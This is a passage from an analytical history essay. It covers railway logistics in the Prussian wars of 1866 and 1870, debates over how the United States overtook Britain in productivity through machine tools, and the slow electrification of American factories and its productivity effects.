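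No French body had the authority to coordinate the army's demands. Ministry officials, quartermasters and individual officers all sent instructions directly to the railways, and these often conflicted. At Metz, a large station that could unload 930 wagons a day, supply officers refused to unload because they did not know whether their troops would stay. Railway staff prepared forty trains to move a corps, but the army cancelled the order, repeated it and cancelled it again. Meanwhile, the chief supply officer in Metz asked Paris for a million rations, when much of what he needed may have been standing in the sidings. The Germans eventually captured 16,000 French railway wagons, many of them loaded, and used them for their own transport.

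The French government had known about the problem. Its army had travelled quickly by train to Italy in 1859 but had gone hungry there. In March 1869 the war minister, Marshal Niel, set up a commission of officers and railway managers, which met 29 times and drafted a system much like the Prussian one. Niel died before the army adopted it, and France went to war under regulations from 1851 and 1855.

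### Supply beyond the railhead

Prussia succeeded in moving troops by rail but not in keeping them supplied with food. In *When demigods rode rails*, a chapter that first appeared in 1977, the military historian Martin van Creveld (2023) argues that railways mattered greatly for the initial deployment but very little for supplying the armies once they had marched away from the railhead, the last usable station. He argues more broadly that armies before 1914 could feed themselves only while they kept moving and taking what they needed from fresh countryside.

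In 1866 contractors and railway companies sent Prussian supplies forward without knowing whether anyone could unload them. The Berlin commission could no longer manage the traffic because Moltke had taken his railway expert with him into the field. Bread baked in Berlin rotted near the Austrian border, and about 18,000 tons of supplies went to waste in railway wagons. The Prussians did not pursue the beaten Austrians after Königgrätz, and Kelley thinks hunger was one likely reason, along with the thousands of wounded on the battlefield.

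The pattern recurred on a larger scale in 1870. On 5 September, 2,322 loaded railway wagons stood on five lines with enough food to supply one German army for 26 days. Horse-drawn wagons were supposed to carry supplies from the railhead to the troops, but by mid-October the First Army had only 20 of its original 2,000 road vehicles left. The Germans ate well in August mainly because they were crossing rich farmland at harvest time. They also needed little ammunition, since the average infantryman fired 56 cartridges in the whole war, slightly fewer than he carried on his back.

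The siege of Paris, which began in September, fits van Creveld's account less well. A besieging army of 200,000 could not keep moving to find food, so Moltke had to put thousands of soldiers to work harvesting and processing French crops. He also wanted to bombard the city, but the guns and shells were too heavy to bring from Germany by road. French fortresses blocked the railway until late September, and the demolition of bridges and tunnels delayed trains for another two months. Trains reached the siege area on 22 November, the bombardment started on 5 January 1871, and Paris surrendered later that month. The lack of a working railway held up the whole siege, even though railways had done little for supply in the short, mobile part of the war.

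### Numbers, weapons and command

Railways helped to determine where the first battles took place and how many men each side had there, but they are much less useful for explaining who won. In 1866, about 254,000 Prussians entered Bohemia and about 240,000 Austrians and their allies were at Königgrätz, so neither side had a great advantage in numbers. Prussian infantry had the needle gun, a breech-loading rifle that could fire about four times as fast as the muzzle-loaders of most other armies. Austria had the better artillery, and one of the Prussian armies never found firing positions for 80 of its guns.

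In 1870 the balance of weapons reversed. The new French rifle, the Chassepot, had a much longer range than the needle gun, but German steel cannon outclassed the French artillery. The German field armies numbered about 380,000 men, against perhaps 250,000 French troops near the frontier at the start of August. Railways brought the German troops to the frontier on time, but Germany had that many because of conscription and a large trained reserve.

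French commanders made France's disadvantage worse. They let the Germans trap one of the two main French armies in Metz, and the other surrendered at Sedan with Emperor Napoleon III. The historian Michael Howard, quoted in the blog essay *The Franco-Prussian War* (2009), blamed the defeat at Sedan on a faulty military system as well as faulty command. The railway evidence supports his view, because the confusion at Metz began before any French general had lost a battle.

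Railways were probably necessary to Prussia's quick victory in 1866. If Prussia had had only one line, its late start would have forced it to fight on its own territory or wait. The case is weaker for 1870. French trains carried 300,000 men in 19 days, so a better-organised army could have used them to meet the Germans on more equal terms. France lost despite its better track, which suggests that organisation mattered more than the network.

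### How quickly rivals copied the system

Austria had adopted a similar organisation by 1869, since Niel's commission used both the German and the Austrian systems as models. France began again in November 1872, with a permanent commission of officers, officials and railway managers under the war ministry. By 1883 it had issued 17 laws, decrees and instructions. It combined them into a single system through two decrees in 1884 and revised that system in 1889. French military journals followed every important change in the Prussian rules. Prussia was also still correcting its mistakes, and in 1872 it took railways away from an overloaded department that also handled roads, hospitals, prisoners and the post.

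Building track took longer than writing rules. According to Mitchell, the Freycinet Plan, a French public works programme of the late 1870s, included nearly 8,000 kilometres of railway that would serve as a covert military network. Germany continued to build faster, and by 1914 its railway system was nearly the largest in Europe.

By 1914, however, having more track no longer gave Germany a decisive lead. Pratt judged the French railways fully equal to the German ones when war broke out that year. He was writing in wartime Britain and had reasons to flatter an ally, but events support his judgment. That September, France moved troops by rail from its eastern frontier in time to help stop the German advance at the Marne.

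The Stockton and Darlington Railway, the first public railway to use steam locomotives, opened in England in 1825. Railways played a prominent part in a European war 34 years later, in Italy in 1859. In 1866, 41 years after the opening, they helped Prussia defeat Austria decisively, at about the time they were adding most to British productivity. Prussia's organisational advantage over Austria lasted only about three years after 1866. Its advantage over France ended some time between 1872 and the decrees of 1884, but the two countries fought no war in those years that would show more precisely when.

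## Machine tools and America's overtaking of Britain, 1870–1914

Britain was the most productive of the great powers in 1870. By 1914 the United States had overtaken it, though American military primacy came only in the 1940s. Germany had the strongest army in Europe by 1914, but its output per person was still only about 70 per cent of Britain's. Some scholars attribute the American lead to early control of new industries such as chemicals, steel and electrical goods, while Jeffrey Ding attributes it to the spread of machine tools through ordinary manufacturing.

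### How far Britain fell behind

According to *The rise and fall of great technologies and powers*, the American economy was 1.2 times the size of Britain's in 1871 and 3.4 times in 1913. Over the same period, Germany's economy went from three-quarters the size of Britain's to 14 per cent larger. Britain made 32 per cent of the world's industrial goods in 1870 and 15 per cent in 1913, when the United States made 36 per cent.

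When America overtook Britain depends on the measure. American output per worker rose from 90 per cent of the British level in 1871 to 118 per cent in 1911, while German output per worker rose from 60 to 76 per cent. *Labor Productivity in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Broadberry and Irwin, 2004) dates the decisive American lead in output per worker to the 1890s. The lead in output per person came after 1900, because a smaller share of Americans than of Britons worked. Britain may have been slightly ahead in total factor productivity as late as 1910. *Changing Economic Leadership* (Frankema, Woltjer and Smits) puts the overtaking earlier than the widely used Maddison figures do.

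### The leading-sector theory

The political scientists Robert Gilpin, George Modelski and William Thompson are among the main proponents of the leading-sector theory. In their account, a cluster of breakthroughs creates a new, fast-growing industry. Firms in one country do most of the inventing and have few competitors at first, so they earn monopoly profits at home and abroad. Modelski and Thompson call this early monopoly "fairly extreme". The industry's growth also benefits its suppliers and customers, and the country pulls ahead while the industry is young. Later, foreigners copy the technology and growth slows. Wellisz (2024), reviewing the book that grew out of Ding's thesis, names Paul Kennedy among the historians who popularised the theory.

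German chemistry is the leading-sector account's main example for these years. German firms were the first to build scientific research into chemical production, and by 1913 they made 140,000 tons of dyestuffs a year, at least 85 per cent of the world total. Steel is the best American example. The United States made a fifth as much steel as Britain in 1871 and 4.6 times as much in 1912. The other leading sectors usually listed are electrical equipment and, at the end of the period, cars.

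### Interchangeable parts

According to Ding's diffusion theory, a country overtakes its rivals when it spreads a general-purpose technology through more of its economy than they do, wherever the inventions came from. For 1870–1914, he identifies that technology as interchangeable manufacture, often called the American system.

Traditional gunsmiths filed each gun's parts to fit one another, so a part from one gun rarely fitted another gun. In the American system, a part passed along a row of machine tools, each set up for a single cut. If the cuts were accurate enough, any trigger fitted any gun, and workers with little training could assemble them. Many factories fell short of perfect interchangeability, but more uniform parts still allowed much larger production runs. The main tools were the turret lathe of 1845, the universal milling machine of 1861 and the automatic lathe of 1870.

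The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg explained how machine tools spread between industries. Makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars all had to drill, mill and grind metal, so a toolmaker who solved a problem for one could sell the solution to the others. The machine tool industry stayed small, with 409 firms and $31.5 million of output in 1914, and studies of leading sectors overlook it. But the number of American workers who could potentially use machine tools rose from 95,000 in 1850 to almost 1.5 million in 1910.

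Ding stresses ordinary technical skill, as he does in his account of Britain's earlier rise. He uses "skill infrastructure" to mean the education and training that widen a country's supply of engineers. American universities set up specialised engineering programmes, and technical high schools, trade institutes and machine-tool associations also spread engineering knowledge. Germany was stronger in scientific education and industrial research, but Ding thinks these mattered less for productivity at the time.

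### Dyes, steel and machine tools compared

Most of the new industries matured too late to explain why America overtook Britain in the 1890s. American chemical output was worth $92 million in 1905, less than a third of the value of tobacco production, and the country had only seven dye makers in 1914. Americans owned just 8,000 cars in 1900, and Ford did not install the moving assembly line until 1913. Most of the gains that factories got from electricity came after 1914. Machine tools fit the dates better. Sewing-machine, bicycle and car makers adopted improved metal-cutting methods one after another between 1880 and 1910, and the McCormick company fully adopted interchangeable manufacture for its harvesting machines in the early 1880s.

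Steel also fits the dates, because American and German output passed Britain's by the early 1890s. But neither country monopolised the inventions. Ding's list of major innovations between 1850 and 1914 has 29 entries for steel, chemicals, electricity and motor vehicles. German firms introduced nine, American and British firms six each and French firms five, and the other three had no single home. The Americans did not live off foreign customers either, since trade brought in only 8 per cent of their national income in 1913, against 26 per cent of Britain's. (Steelmakers may have earned monopoly profits at home, but those mostly moved money from some Americans to others.)

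Ding also denies that German steelmakers were technically superior. They mostly made cheap steel by the Thomas process, while Britain specialised in better, more expensive open-hearth steel. British firms bought some of the German steel, improved it and re-exported it. He adds that Britain exported about 40 per cent more steel than either rival in 1922. That figure is weak evidence about the years before 1914, because Germany had lost Lorraine's steelworks by 1922.

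Electricity is the clearest example of a technology that Britain helped invent but the United States used more. The British engineer Charles Parsons demonstrated a practical steam turbine in 1884, and one economic historian ranks it as the most critical innovation for commercial electric power. Yet in 1912 the United States generated about five times as much electricity per person as Britain and two and a half times as much as Germany. The pattern was the same for machine tools. Britain's were of higher quality throughout the period, but in 1907 American manufacturers used more than twice as much horsepower per hour worked as their British or German counterparts. British engineers who toured American factories in the 1850s had noticed special machines for single operations "in almost all branches of industry".

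Productivity growth was also broad. Nearly 60 per cent of a sample of 80 American manufacturing industries raised their output per hour by 1 to 3 per cent a year between 1899 and 1909. The sectors closest to the period's great inventions, including chemicals, electricity and the internal combustion engine, accounted for only 29 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity. This pattern counts against the leading-sector theory but supports the machine-tool explanation only indirectly, because many unrelated improvements would produce the same statistics.

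Germany is a problem for both theories. It had a near-monopoly in dyes but still did not catch Britain, which is hard to reconcile with the leading-sector account. But its output per worker rose by 27 per cent relative to Britain's between 1871 and 1911, not much less than the American gain of 31 per cent. The Americans overtook Britain largely because they started closer to its level. Ding replies in effect that moving past the leader is harder than catching up, since there is nobody left to copy. That is reasonable, but the difference between American and German performance is still smaller than the final ranking implies.

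### An American lead that was already old

The most serious evidence against machine tools as the cause comes from the productivity of individual sectors. Broadberry and Irwin calculated American output per worker as a percentage of the British level:

| Sector | 1840 | 1870 | 1890 | 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 78 | 92 | 97 | 109 |
| Manufacturing | 239 | 183 | 194 | 202 |
| Services | 85 | 77 | 104 | 119 |
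| Whole economy | 94 | 94 | 100 | 125 |

American factory workers already produced more than twice as much as British ones in 1840, before the turret lathe existed. The American economy as a whole lagged because almost half of its workers were still on farms in 1869, compared with 22 per cent in Britain, and a farm worker produced much less than a factory worker. Farm workers also worked far fewer hours a year, so the gap in output per hour was smaller. By 1909 farming's share of American workers had fallen to 30 per cent.

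Between 1870 and 1910, productivity in American manufacturing rose only about 10 per cent relative to British manufacturing. Even if manufacturing had made up a third of the economy, that would have raised overall American productivity by 3 or 4 per cent relative to Britain's. The actual gain was about 33 per cent, so manufacturing's productivity gain explains little of it. Broadberry (1998), in *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?*, also concludes that the United States and Germany caught up mainly by moving workers out of farming and improving their services.

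In services, the Americans pulled ahead by handling large volumes at low margins. Railway companies developed the method, and steamship lines, city trams, and telegraph and telephone companies took it up. American output per worker in transport and utilities rose from 88 per cent of the British level in 1870 to 191 per cent in 1910. Department stores and mail-order houses tried something similar, with less success. London's bankers stayed ahead until the First World War.

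The evidence supports Ding's general claim, that broad use mattered more than early monopoly, better than his choice of machine tools as the technology responsible. He could plausibly argue that machine tools helped to produce the locomotives, typewriters and harvesters that other sectors used, and that manufacturing drew workers away from the land. But British farmers and railway companies could buy machines too, and nobody has measured how much of the American gain in services came from interchangeable parts.

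### Land, ore, customers and immigrants

In 1962 the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk linked the American lead in manufacturing to the availability of land. Because workers could farm for themselves, factory labor was scarce and expensive, so manufacturers had good reason to replace it with machines. American machines also used wood and metal freely, which suited a country with plenty of raw materials and few skilled craftsmen. Britain had more craftsmen and fewer raw materials, and kept to more flexible methods that relied on craft skill. Alexander Field found that American manufacturers did not use more capital overall than British ones, which seems to contradict Habakkuk. But most capital was in buildings, so the Americans may still have used more machinery.

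Mining companies opened vast iron ranges near Lake Superior in the late 1880s and early 1890s, increasing the supply of ore while the United States was overtaking Britain. The price of American iron and steel exports fell sharply, and the United States became a net exporter of manufactured goods for the first time. American customers also wanted more uniform products than Europeans did, which made long production runs profitable.

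Even with as many mechanical engineers as the United States, British manufacturers would have had less reason to mechanise, because their skilled workers were cheaper and their customers wanted more variety. This weakens the case that engineering education was the decisive difference between the two countries.

Immigration did more to enlarge the American economy than to make it more efficient. More than 20 million people moved to the United States between 1870 and 1914. The American population grew from about 40 million to 97 million, while Britain's grew from about 31 million to 46 million. This faster population growth accounts for roughly half of America's gain in total output relative to Britain. Immigration may also have raised output per person a little, since most immigrants were of working age, but it cannot explain why each worker produced more.

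### Critics of the diffusion theory

In the *Asia Policy* roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) largely accept that earlier scholars paid too much attention to invention. Drezner, though, calls Ding's theory "apolitical" because its governments face no choices or trade-offs, although new technology creates winners and losers who fight over policy. He also doubts its value for prediction, because analysts may not know which technologies are general-purpose until they have spread. If a technology takes decades to shift power, the transition begins long before anyone can see it, and few politicians have a reason to act that early.

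Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding does not specify in advance which training institutions work, and so risks judging institutions to be good because the technology spread. They would also like more on how trade rules, foreign suppliers and rival governments affect the spread of technology within a country. The historian Victor Seow asks who decides what counts as successful uptake. His question applies to the rise in potential machine-tool users, because that figure does not show how many of those workers had a machine or how much they used it.

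In his reply, Ding points to Sergio Petralia's method of estimating how general a technology is by counting the different classes of patents that use its vocabulary. Ding argues that institutions have changed in form, from night lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, but still serve to broaden engineering knowledge. He suggests that policies for diffusion lack a strong lobby because their benefits are spread thinly, and that decentralised systems may respond faster to new demands for skills. He leaves both political ideas to future research, and says that his job was to explain how technological revolutions affect great powers, not to make the answer easy for policymakers to apply.

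The patent method addresses part of Drezner's objection about prediction. The reply on institutions is weaker, because some school or association that taught a technology can be found in almost any country that adopted it widely. A stricter test would count engineers in each country before the technology spread. Drezner's point about politics still holds, and it matters even more for turning wealth into military power.

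### From productivity leadership to military primacy

On Beckley's net measure, which multiplies total output by output per person, the United States was almost four times as strong as Britain by 1913. Its military strength lagged far behind. Its army ranked fourteenth in the world around 1890, behind Bulgaria's, and its navy was weaker than Italy's, according to figures from Fareed Zakaria's book quoted in The Mises Review's *Foreign Policy as Pseudo-Science* (1998). The country had the technology, but Mitrovich notes in *The Fateful Triangle* that it made full use of steam, steel and long-range guns at sea only when it began its "New Navy" in the late 1880s.

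In *From Wealth to Power*, Zakaria attributes the gap to the weakness of the federal government. He distinguishes national power, the resources of a whole country, from state power, the part its government can extract and direct. Presidents after the Civil War wanted more territory and influence, but they had a small civil service and faced a Senate determined to control foreign policy. William Seward, secretary of state in the 1860s, wanted Cuba but gave up because he expected Congress to block him.

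State power grew between the late 1870s and the late 1890s. The federal government reformed the civil service, enlarged the armed forces and the foreign service, and gave the president more control. In 1898 President William McKinley led the country into war with Spain, and the United States gained Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines. Two years later he sent troops to China without consulting Congress. Zakaria examined 54 opportunities to expand and found that the government took 25 of the 32 that arose between 1889 and 1908, after passing up most of the earlier ones.

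Amr Sabet's review of Zakaria's *From Wealth to Power* finds the argument nearly circular, because economic growth created the need for a professional bureaucracy, so national power helps explain state power. The Mises Review adds that Zakaria counted decisions both to expand and not to expand as confirmations, which makes his theory hard to refute. These criticisms of the test are fair, but if growth did slowly produce a stronger government, the time that took would be part of the lag.

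State weakness cannot explain the delay after 1900. The United States raised an army of about four million for the First World War, although its troops in France were still using mostly French guns and aircraft when the fighting ended, 19 months after Congress declared war. The government then sent most of the soldiers home. In 1922 it agreed by treaty to battleship parity with Britain, and in 1939 its army had fewer than 200,000 men. Ryan points out in *A theory of growing concerns* that Zakaria concedes his theory does not help to explain American policy in the 1930s. By then the federal government could tax incomes and borrow on a huge scale, but voters and Congress did not want another European war.

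A rival theory, defensive realism, holds that states seek security and expand when they feel threatened. Zakaria argues that it fails to explain American behavior in the nineteenth century, when the United States pulled back in the face of foreign threats. It fits the military buildup that began in 1940 much better. After Germany defeated France that June, Congress voted enormous sums for ships and aircraft, and after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the country converted most of its heavy industry to war production. Military spending rose from under 2 per cent of national output in 1939 to more than a third in 1944. By 1945 the United States had 12 million people in uniform and a navy larger than all others combined.

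The United States overtook Britain in output per worker about half a century after the turret lathe of 1845, and became the leading military power nearly half a century after that. American rearmament took only about five years because the factories, engineers and machine tools already existed.

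## Electric power in American factories, 1880–1930

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in New York in 1882, and manufacturers probably first used it to drive machines in 1883. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving American factory machinery. Their share reached half by 1919, but manufacturing productivity did not jump until the following decade, about 36 years after the first factory motor. By then the United States had already overtaken Britain, but electricity helps to explain why the American lead kept growing. The case became the standard example of a slow technology after David (1990) used it in *The Dynamo & the Computer* to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

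### From one engine to many motors

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine usually drove every machine. Leather belts carried its motion to iron or steel line shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts from the line shafts turned shorter countershafts, and belts from the countershafts drove the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. All the shafting turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were working. A breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory. Workers spent much of their time filling oilers and tightening belts, and fires spread through the holes that let belts pass between floors.

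At first, owners who bought a motor put it where the steam engine had been. In 1895, at the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement turned shafts that drove 1,200 looms. The electricity came by wire from a dam upriver, which saved coal, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

During the 1890s some manufacturers moved to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one set of machines. Each department could then run or stop independently of the others. General Electric's works at Schenectady used 43 motors in this way. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to its main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power by belts from a single engine. Group drive typically cut coal consumption by 20 to 25 per cent.

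Unit drive gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. A few manufacturers tried this before 1900, but it became the most common method only after the First World War. Nobody collected figures on how many factories used each system, so Devine infers the date from engineers' debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools. In 1926 a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many purposes.

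Horsepower statistics support Devine's dating. Unit drive often needs five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor must handle its own machine's peak load, and machines in a group rarely all peak together. Installed horsepower per unit of capital barely changed between 1889 and 1919, then rose by more than a third over the next ten years.

### What a motor on each machine made possible

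Saving energy was a minor benefit, because fuel or purchased current usually made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said that he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

The main benefit of giving each machine its own motor was that managers could arrange the factory more freely. They could put machines in the order of the work, so materials moved steadily forward instead of back and forth across the building. With no shafts overhead, travelling cranes could reach any part of the floor, and workers could take portable tools to a heavy casting instead of moving the casting to the tools. Lamps and skylights could go where belts had been. A failed motor stopped only one machine. Machines also ran at steadier speeds because they no longer relied on belts, which tended to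 slip under heavy loads.

In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, reported that factories often raised their output by 20 to 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, and manufacturers with disappointing results were probably less eager to report them.

A manufacturer usually needed a new building to get the full benefit of electric power. Many older factories had several storeys, and their walls had to be strong enough to support the shafting. A factory designed for unit drive, with a motor on each machine, could have a single storey and lighter walls, and its architect could plan it around the path of the work. An owner who put motors into an old mill saved some coal and avoided some stoppages, but still had to move materials between floors. There were exceptions, such as the Government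 Printing Office in Washington, which fitted 40 more presses into its existing floor space after it removed the shafts.

### The jump in productivity after 1919

The table sets Devine's figures for motors beside the economist John Kendrick's indexes of manufacturing productivity, converted so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
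|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour in American factories grew by about 1.2 per cent a year for two decades, then by 5.6 per cent a year in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling since at least 1879, also turned sharply upwards. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, calculate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by only 0.2 per cent a year between 1909 and 1919 and by 5.3 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Over the 1920s it rose more than three times as much in manufacturing as in the private economy as a whole, and more than five times as much as on farms, nine-tenths of which still had no electricity in 1930.

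In the 1920s, total factor productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major manufacturing groups. In the exception, transport equipment, productivity had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade. David and Wright use the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth that rises evenly, like yeast, and growth that pops up in scattered places, like mushrooms. Growth in the 1920s was of the first kind, so they look for causes that affected most factories at once. Electricity is an obvious candidate. Industries that electrified more also tended to raise their output per unit of capital more, as one would expect if motors replaced expensive shafting and kept machines running more of the time.

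David found that total factor productivity growth in manufacturing accelerated by about 5 percentage points between the 1910s and the 1920s, and that growth in the capacity of factories' electric motors accounted statistically for about half of that, or 2.5 points. This correlation does not prove that the motors caused the gain, because industries with good prospects would have bought more new equipment of all kinds, including motors.

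Timing also complicates the case that electricity caused the productivity surge. Electric motors' share of factory power rose by about 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919, when productivity grew slowly, and by 25 points over the next decade, when it grew rapidly. This pattern is consistent with unit drive and new layouts producing most of the gain and electric power itself producing little, but also with much of the surge having nothing to do with motors.

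### Why manufacturers waited

A steam engine and its shafting could last for decades. While they still worked, replacing them rarely paid, because the owner compared their running costs with the full price of a new electric system. David and Wright consider this the main reason for slow adoption before the 1920s. Investment boomed in that decade, and many firms built new factories, which had no old equipment to replace.

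Power was also hard to buy. In 1909, 64 per cent of the motor capacity in factories ran on current that the manufacturers generated themselves. A firm that wanted motors often had to build a power station too, which many small firms could not afford. Electric utilities then cut their costs by using steam turbines and alternating current. Turbines were cheaper than steam engines and had greater economies of scale, and alternating current could be sent over long distances. By 1919, utilities supplied the current for 57 per cent of factories' motor capacity. The price of their power, adjusted for inflation, began to fall substantially between 1914 and 1917.

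Local regulation had contributed to the high price of electricity. Utilities were difficult to combine into larger systems while town and city governments controlled them. State regulation let them largely escape local control, and holding companies could then raise capital and link many local systems into regional networks. These networks could keep big, efficient power stations busy.

Machine makers and engineers also needed time. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products for separate motors, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Installing a motor did not guarantee higher output, so a manufacturer needed someone who knew how to plan production around it. Some utilities provided this expertise. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to factories and do the engineering and installation for free, and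 its head of sales, Sarah Sheridan, used engineers to sell customers a complete system. These examples suggest that expertise was scarce, but nobody has measured how much the scarcity slowed adoption.

### Cheap power near hydroelectric stations

If factories needed decades to reorganise, their productivity should have risen slowly even where power was cheap. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Powering Up Productivity*, using records of industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Hydroelectric stations produced cheap electricity, but sending it far was difficult or expensive in the early years, so nearby factories had an advantage. That advantage should have mattered most to industries that already used a lot of power in 1890, such as flour milling and ice making.

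Economists measured how much more productivity grew in power-intensive industries than in others, and compared that gap in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric station with the gap in counties farther away. By 1900 the power-intensive industries near a station had gained an extra 4 per cent in output per worker. The figure reached about 11 per cent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. But when they compared industries across the country without regard to location, the gains did not appear until 1930. They conclude that factories could benefit quickly once they had cheap power, and that high prices and lack of supply held back electrification more than the need to reorganise did.

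The evidence is better for 1920 than for 1900. The main measure uses a 1912 map of power stations, so it may count some counties as close to hydropower before any stations were built nearby. When Fiszbein and colleagues used a 1900 list of stations, their estimates were much less precise and showed gains only by 1920.

If energy bills were typically 3 per cent of costs or less, lowering them cannot by itself explain how cheap power raised productivity by 11 per cent. Industries that used a lot of power spent more than average on energy, but those near the stations also changed how they worked. They used more capital per worker, hired more low-skilled production workers and relied less on craftsmen. Reorganisation was therefore probably still important, but factories with cheap power seem to have managed it within about ten years.

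### Old and new cotton mills in North Carolina

The census records of individual factories from this period no longer exist, so most studies rely on totals for whole industries. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) instead uses reports from North Carolina's labour department, which covered 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent in those years.

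After a mill adopted electricity, its output per worker rose by about 10 per cent relative to mills that did not, and its total factor productivity by about 9 per cent. Electrified mills had more spindles and horsepower per worker, but this explains little of the gain. They were no more likely to run night shifts, and their products did not become clearly more valuable. Damron therefore attributes most of the improvement to better arrangement of the machines. This is plausible, but Damron reached it by ruling out other explanations, because the mills did not report their layouts.

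Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 per cent more per worker than mills without it, while those that combined it with steam or water had no clear advantage. This fits the idea that old equipment limited the gains from electricity. However, the comparison does not follow the same mills over time, so the all-electric mills may have produced more because they had better managers.

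New mills adopted electricity sooner than old ones, and after 1915 nearly all new mills opened with it. Of the 136 mills that started up after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity. Of those 19, three had taken over existing factories and five were in towns where no other mill had electric power. Among established mills, those with steam engines switched sooner than those with water wheels, whose power cost very little once the wheel was in place. Larger mills also switched sooner, but more productive ones did not.

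It is less certain that new plants gained more from electricity than old ones. Damron followed 1,140 factories outside the textile industry from 1915 to 1920. Productivity at those that electrified rose by less than the overall productivity gap between electric and non-electric factories. New factories may have made better use of electricity, or the gap may exist partly because better firms were more likely to choose it.

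Damron's records also support the argument about the supply of power. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric station were more likely to use electricity, while those 30 to 70 kilometres away were no more likely to use it than factories farther away. Corporations were also much more likely than individual owners to have electricity, mostly because they had more capital and worked in different industries.

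A region with few old factories could overtake one with many. In 1929 purchased electricity provided 77 per cent of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills but only 41 per cent in those of Massachusetts, where the industry was much older.

### How much of the surge came from electricity

The results from the cotton mills imply a smaller role for electricity than David's estimate does. Growth of 5.3 per cent a year raises total factor productivity by about 68 per cent in a decade. Motors already supplied half of the power in 1919, but even if every American factory had begun the 1920s without electricity, adopted it during the decade and gained 9 per cent, electricity would account for only about a sixth of the increase. For it to account for half, every factory would have needed to gain about 30 per cent, the upper end of the range Crocker gave in 1901.

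Cotton mills may be a poor guide to the rest of manufacturing. They already ran long rows of similar machines, so they probably had less to gain from a new layout than car or engine factories did. Damron's records also do not distinguish group drive from unit drive, so they may miss much of the gain from switching from group to unit drive, as many factories did in the 1920s. Damron reports that growth accounting studies, including David's, attribute between a quarter and a half of manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to electrification. The evidence from the mills makes the lower end of that range more believable.

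David and Wright give equal attention to the labour market. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States. The war interrupted it, and Congress restricted immigration permanently in the early 1920s. Relative to other prices, the hourly wages of industrial workers were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers chose their workers more carefully and kept them longer.

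This change was largely independent of electricity, but each made the other more valuable. Expensive labour gave manufacturers a reason to mechanise the carrying and lifting that many unskilled workers had done. In a factory where materials flowed continuously, one careless worker could also hold up everyone else, so it was worth paying for reliable workers. Ford's moving assembly line spread in the same years, partly because the company was willing to explain its methods. Separate motors suited the assembly line well, though Ford's own Highland Park factory still used some group drive. Because these changes depended on one another, no calculation can separate their contributions exactly.

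### Britain and Japan

David and Wright compare the American surge with what happened in Britain and Japan, which helps to separate local causes from general ones.

| Country | Growth of manufacturing total factor productivity before the surge | Growth during the surge |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% a year (1909–19) | 5.3% a year (1919–29) |
| Britain | 0.6% a year (1873–1913) | 1.9% a year (1924–37) |
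| Japan | 2.2% a year (1908–20) | 4.3% a year (1920–30) |

Output per unit of capital rose in every group of British manufacturing industries between 1924 and 1937, after a long decline in the sector as a whole. The American and British economies were very different in these years, so the similarity between them suggests that electric motors saved capital wherever manufacturers adopted them widely.

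When cheap power arrived depended on local institutions. Britain had many small electricity companies, and before 1914 only the North East had a large regional network. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. Manufacturing productivity grew faster from 1929 to 1937 than from 1924 to 1929, despite the Depression. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones.

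Measured against wholesale prices, manufacturing wages rose by about 4.5 per cent a year in both the United States and Britain between 1913 and 1924. This weakens the argument that the end of mass immigration caused the American surge, because Britain had a much smaller surge despite a similar rise in wages.

David and Wright suggest that American firms responded better than British ones because they were long used to paying high wages. They could also hire many high-school graduates, who could read and calculate well enough to learn new routines on the shop floor. But Britain had also lost export markets, and an overvalued pound made its goods expensive abroad, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of schooling or management.

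Japan had less steam equipment to replace. Many small weaving firms went directly from hand looms to looms with electric motors, because a steam engine had been too expensive for them. By 1930 Japanese factories had electrified more completely than American ones, using technology that came entirely from abroad. The Japanese productivity figures in the table come from the economist Ryoshin Minami. Older estimates show slower growth in the 1920s than in the years before and after, so it is uncertain whether Japan had a surge similar to the American one.

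Britain and Japan needed less time than the United States to electrify their factories, because American and European engineers had already solved many of the problems. But America's already large lead over Britain in output per worker grew during the 1920s, and electrifying British factories in the 1930s did not close it. Britain and Japan matched American factories in the use of electric power but not in productivity, which is a problem for explanations of national power that rely mainly on how widely a country uses a technology.

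## Electricity, submarines and the atomic bomb in military power

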